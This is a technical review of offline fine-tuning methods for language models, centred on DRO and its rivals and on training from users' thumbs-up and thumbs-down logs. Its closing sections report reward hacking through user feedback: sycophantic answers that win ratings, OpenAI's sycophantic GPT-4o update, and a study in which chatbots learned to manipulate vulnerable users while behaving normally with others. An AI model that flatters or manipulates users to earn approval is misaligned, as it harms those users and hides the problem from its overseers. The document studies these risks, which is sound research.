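Ji and colleagues also tested the models with random sampling and tried both Qwen models on AIME, a harder competition, which makes 14 comparisons with each method in all. DRO beat KTO in all nine on Gemma and Qwen2.5, often by a wide margin, but KTO won four of the five on Qwen2. DRO beat DPO in six of the 14, so neither was clearly better.

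DRO's large wins over KTO are probably due largely to tuning. Ji and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for DRO but gave KTO the settings they had chosen for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's, and they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of about this size. On Gemma, KTO ran at a hundredth of that rate and did worse on GSM8K than plain supervised fine-tuning.

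The comparison with DPO is more informative, because Ji and colleagues tuned both methods. It shows that DRO can roughly match DPO without preference pairs, but the conditions were favourable. Every solution came from the reference policy, so the training data matched the starting model, and 20 solutions per problem gave the value network ample data. DRO was also slower to train, taking about six hours on Gemma and Qwen2, while DPO and KTO took four.

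On Qwen2.5, rejection sampling beat both DRO and KTO on every test and needed only about an hour of training. On MATH with random sampling, rejection sampling solved 66.1% of the problems and DRO solved 55.4%. DRO did worse even though learning from incorrect solutions should have given it an advantage. One possible reason is that DRO's squared penalty grows with response length, and Qwen2.5 writes much longer solutions than Gemma.

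### One action or many?

Ji and colleagues instead attribute DRO's weakness on long solutions to the way it treats a whole response as a single action with a single rating. If a solution goes wrong in its fifth line, DRO lowers the probability of the entire text, including the four correct lines.

DQO treats every token as a separate action and learns a value for every partial response. A token should become more likely if the value after it is higher than the value before it. In one incorrect Gemma solution, the predicted value fell from 0.67 to 0.10 after a wrong equation, which shows where the mistake was. The value later rose to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong. When the whole response counts as one action, DQO's loss reduces to DRO's.

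This refinement helped little on Gemma, where DQO led DRO by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH in the table. Even that lead may not come from the token-level values, because DQO also uses importance sampling, with capped weights to limit noise. When Ji and colleagues removed the weights from the policy's loss, DQO's accuracy on GSM8K fell below 59%, lower than DRO's. On Qwen2.5, DQO's lead was much larger, at 7.3 points on MATH. That fits the idea that treating a whole response as a single action works better for short responses than long ones, though Ji and colleagues report no test on Qwen2.5 that separates the effect of the token-level values from that of the importance weights.

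In *ShiQ*, a later paper, a team at Cohere that included Richemond fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless responses. DRO and DPO reached a narrower range of rewards than either ShiQ or CoPG, a method that applies the squared loss to two scored responses to the same prompt. The team tested the variance form of DRO, which has no value network, so the results are weaker evidence about DRO-V than they appear to be. CoPG subtracts a second response to the same prompt, and the variance form has no equivalent, so CoPG's better result is further evidence that a value specific to the prompt helps. The team also ran ShiQ, CoPG and DPO on UltraFeedback, but not DRO.

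## When does DRO suit real feedback data?

DRO-V needs only a log of rated responses, with no preference pairs, reward model or newly generated text, so its main overhead is the second network. Richemond and colleagues trained their 770-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps in about 21 hours on 16 Google TPU v5e chips. Their 3-billion-parameter model took about two days to train for 20,000 steps on 32 chips.

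DRO can use stars or scores as well as thumbs, and it can handle unbalanced ratings. Suppose 95% of the ratings for some kind of prompt are thumbs-up, scored as 1, and the rest are thumbs-down, scored as 0. The value network soon predicts about 0.95, so a thumbs-up leaves a gap of 0.05 and a thumbs-down a gap of −0.95. The thumbs-up are 19 times as common, but each has a nineteenth of the effect, so the two labels have about the same total effect. With KTO, developers must set weights by hand to get this balance.

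The scale of the ratings matters because doubling every rating has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving τ. The DRO paper's default of τ = 1 was for ratings with a standard deviation of 1. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are coded as 1 and 0, and 95% are positive, their standard deviation is 0.22, so the equivalent setting would be τ = 0.22.

Matrenok and colleagues noted in 2025 that DRO had no open implementation, and they did not test against it. The method is simple enough to rebuild from the paper. Others have done so to use it as a baseline, including Ji and colleagues, and Faye, Azzag and Lebbah in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025).

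### Getting V without a second network

Most later methods that use DRO's squared loss drop the value network and compute V from several responses to the same prompt. Tang and colleagues call their version AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization) and present DRO's loss as the special case with one response per prompt. With more responses, AGRO sets V for each one to the average of r − τ · log-ratio over the others. For example, if one of eight solutions to a problem is correct, then at the start of training V is 0 for the correct solution, because the other seven failed, and 1/7 for each of the failures.

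Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate V* before training starts. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's responses, so they sample N of those responses, score them and compute

V̂(x) = τ · log[ (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_N/τ)) / N ].

Their method, A*-PO, does this once for every training prompt, with N = 8. It then trains online with the squared loss, generating one new response per prompt at each step. After 11 hours of training on competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 76.2% of the test problems. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used online method that compares each response with the average of its group, reached 73.2% after 20 hours. But Brantley and colleagues ran GRPO with only two responses per group, which makes the average noisy.

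*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell et al., 2026) uses the same estimate and almost the same loss on older responses. In its method, OAPL, a copy of the model generates responses while the original trains on them. Every so often, OAPL updates the copy to the latest weights and discards the old responses. The copy is also the reference policy, so μ and π_ref are the same, which is not true of most user logs.

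OAPL beat GRPO on three mathematics competitions with a 4-billion-parameter model, even though the copy of the model that generated its training responses was up to 50 training steps out of date, compared with at most one for GRPO. In a programming test, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000, with a copy that lagged by about 400 steps. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four saved versions of their model by its score on the test itself, which inflates the result slightly, but not enough to explain a threefold reduction in responses.

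These successes may come more from fresh data than from how V is computed. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested an offline version of A*-PO, which is close to DRO with a precomputed V in place of the value network. Training used eight solutions per problem from the starting model. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 44.8% with A*-PO, 46.2% with KTO and 47.9% with DPO. On two other models, the three methods scored within a point of each other.

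Oh and colleagues blame the fact that training against a wrong solution also penalises the correct steps in it, a problem that no choice of V would fix. Their own method weakens the updates from wrong solutions before this damage builds up, and it raised the average on Qwen3-4B to 51.8%.

### How many samples does an estimate of V* take?

Ritter and colleagues write that for binary rewards, the estimate V̂ converges to V* as long as the model sometimes succeeds. This is compatible with Matrenok and colleagues' earlier calculation that the formula for V̂ needs 10^40 samples when ratings are normally distributed and τ = 0.1. Ritter and colleagues don't discuss that calculation.

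The first number is so large mainly because τ is small. For normally distributed ratings with a variance of 1, the variance of exp(r/τ) divided by its squared mean is exp(1/τ²) − 1. This ratio is more than 10^40 at τ = 0.1 but only 1.7 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, a hundred samples would give an estimate of Z with a typical error of 13%.

Binary rewards have no long tail, but an estimate of V* that converges can still be far off when there are few samples. On the hard prompt from the earlier tables, the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, so V* is 0.25 if τ is 0.5, the value Brantley and colleagues used for this step. With eight samples, there is a 43% chance that none succeeds, and the estimate is then 0. One success gives an estimate of 0.29, and two give 0.48, so eight samples are too few for a prompt this hard. Brantley and colleagues suggest dropping prompts on which every sample fails,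 and Ritter and colleagues did so in their programming test. This removes the worst estimates, but also many of the hardest problems.

Neither team's experiments show that V* can be estimated accurately, because V* depends on τ and both teams used a much larger τ for the estimate than for the loss. Brantley and colleagues used 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for the loss. On the hard prompt, their formula therefore estimates a V of 0.25, when the correct value for their loss is 0.998. For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for the estimate, which would give a V of 0.16 or 0.11 on this prompt, barely above the average reward of 0.10.

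Such a low V did no obvious harm in A*-PO because the method trains on the current policy's own responses, where an error in V cancels out on average. OAPL's responses are older, but Cao and colleagues' result on deliberately low baselines suggests that underestimating V is safer than overestimating it. A low V also makes the initial push against a wrong answer much weaker. So a rough V seems to be good enough when the responses come from a recent version of the model, but we can't assume the same for an old user log.

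AGRO and DRO-V sidestep the sampling problem, because the average that they fit as V has no exponential in it.

### Replacing the rating with its rank

Matrenok and colleagues get rid of the unknown Z by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization), replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference responses spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

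Z = τ · (exp(1/τ) − 1)

At τ = 0.1, this makes V* equal to 0.77, so a response should become more likely only if it beats 77% of the reference policy's responses. A response that beats 90% should become 3.7 times as likely, and a median one should fall to 7% of its old probability. A given τ also has the same effect on every dataset, unlike in DRO.

The quantile keeps the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so a small improvement can count as much as a large one. It also has to be estimated from samples. Matrenok and colleagues generated between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model or, for code, with tests. The estimated quantile is far less noisy than a sampled Z, because a quantile always lies between 0 and 1.

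They trained 225 models with each method and compared the best ones on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline. These are the win rates after a correction for answer length:

| Model | Training data | DPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.4% |
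| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO passed 32.7% and DPO 30.2%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. Overall, QRPO did at least as well as DPO in every case and much better in one. For the best models on Magpie-Air, one reference response per prompt was enough. With one reference, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. This is roughly the information in a preference pair, so the full reward scale can't explain QRPO's lead on Magpie-Air.

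Quantiles don't solve the problem for thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. If a share p of the reference responses to a prompt would earn a thumbs-up, every thumbs-up has a quantile of 1 and every thumbs-down has a quantile of 1 − p. Computing the thumbs-down quantile requires knowing p for each prompt, and a log with one rating per prompt doesn't contain it.

### Which methods work on a bare log?

| Method | Source of V | Responses needed per prompt | Scorer for new responses? |
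|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | value network | one | no |
| KTO | none; one reference point per batch | one | no |
| AGRO | average over the other responses | two or more | only if the log has too few |
| A*-PO | estimate from reference samples | eight samples, then new ones during training | yes |
| OAPL | estimate from the group | a group, eight in the programming test | yes |
| QRPO | exact formula | one, plus 1 to 20 reference samples | yes |

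There is little reason to prefer DRO for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer or run the tests, so developers can score as many responses as they like. DRO is better suited to logs of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who asks for a lentil soup recipe, for example, rates one recipe and leaves, and developers can't find out what that user would have thought of seven others.

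Faye and colleagues propose another method for rated responses, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), which needs neither a value network nor a scorer. It estimates Z by summing π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/τ) over the logged responses to a prompt. This fails when the log has only one response per prompt, because the sum has a single term and the rating cancels out of the loss. Training then pushes the probability of the logged response toward 1, however low its rating.

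An experiment in the same paper comes close to this case. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and Faye and colleagues retrained their models after removing three quarters of the responses. GPT-4o preferred the resulting Llama 3 model to the SFT model 85.4% of the time, compared with 89.5% when only one quarter was removed. If the code follows the printed formula, the ratings had no influence on the model trained with the fewest responses, and that model improved by imitating UltraFeedback's responses.

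They also report that RPO beats DRO, but the comparison is weak evidence about DRO. With Mistral as the judge, RPO won 83% to 85% of comparisons against DRO on three sizes of T5, and 83% to 84% against the SFT model. These similar win rates suggest that DRO learned almost nothing in these runs, whereas Richemond and colleagues found that DRO beat the SFT model about 80% of the time on the same dataset. Poor tuning of DRO seems the most likely explanation.

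A company with only a log can also train a reward model on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use it as a scorer, as Han and colleagues did with heart reactions. It can then use every method in the table, as well as *Reward Alignment Optimization* by Li, Leng and colleagues (2026), which uses a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response. DRO avoids the risk that the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it still requires training a second network. DRO saves less compared with a reward model followed by QRPO than compared with classical RLHF, because QRPO can run on a fixed dataset after a little generation at the start.

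### What does a thumbs-up measure?

All of this assumes that the ratings represent what users think. On a chat service, few users rate answers, and those who do are not a random sample. If 80% of users are happy with an answer, but only 0.1% of the happy users rate it, compared with 1% of the unhappy ones, about 29% of its ratings will be thumbs-up.

DRO can correct for some differences in how generously people rate. If people who ask for poems rate more generously than people who ask for tax advice, the value network can learn a higher V for poems, which cancels the difference. KTO has no such correction. Neither method can correct for a strict user unless something in the prompt identifies that user.

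The value network does not correct for responses that change who clicks. Suppose a second answer to the same question flatters the user. The same 80% are happy with it, but 0.5% of them now click. Its ratings will be 67% thumbs-up, against 29% for the plain answer, although users like the two equally. V is the same for both answers, so the policy is trained on the full difference of 0.38. The optimal policy raises the odds of the flattering answer relative to the plain one by a factor of 1.5 at τ = 1 and 45 at τ = 0.1.

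More data would not reduce this bias. Random errors in the ratings are less of a worry, because DRO's squared loss averages them out. Faye and colleagues also found that adding small amounts of noise to the ratings hardly affected RPO's performance.

Flattery can also win genuine approval, which is harder to correct because the rating then reflects what the user felt. The best-known case is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because it changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small-scale user tests before the release had looked good, which is consistent with users liking the flattery.

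Han and colleagues saw a milder version of this at Meta. Training a model for heart reactions increased them by 28% in a live test, but training harder for them came at the expense of other goals.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more serious failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots with KTO on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

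None of these studies tested DRO. There is no reason to expect it to do better, since its optimal policy depends only on the ratings and the reference policy. A larger τ limits how far the model can move towards flattery, but it limits useful changes by the same amount.

Training offline may help a little. The models in the simulation kept writing new responses and collecting new ratings, so they could discover tactics and then refine them. A single DRO run on an old log can do little more than strengthen habits that an earlier model already had. A company that retrains every month on the latest ratings would lose this protection, because each new log would contain responses the model learned to write in the previous round.
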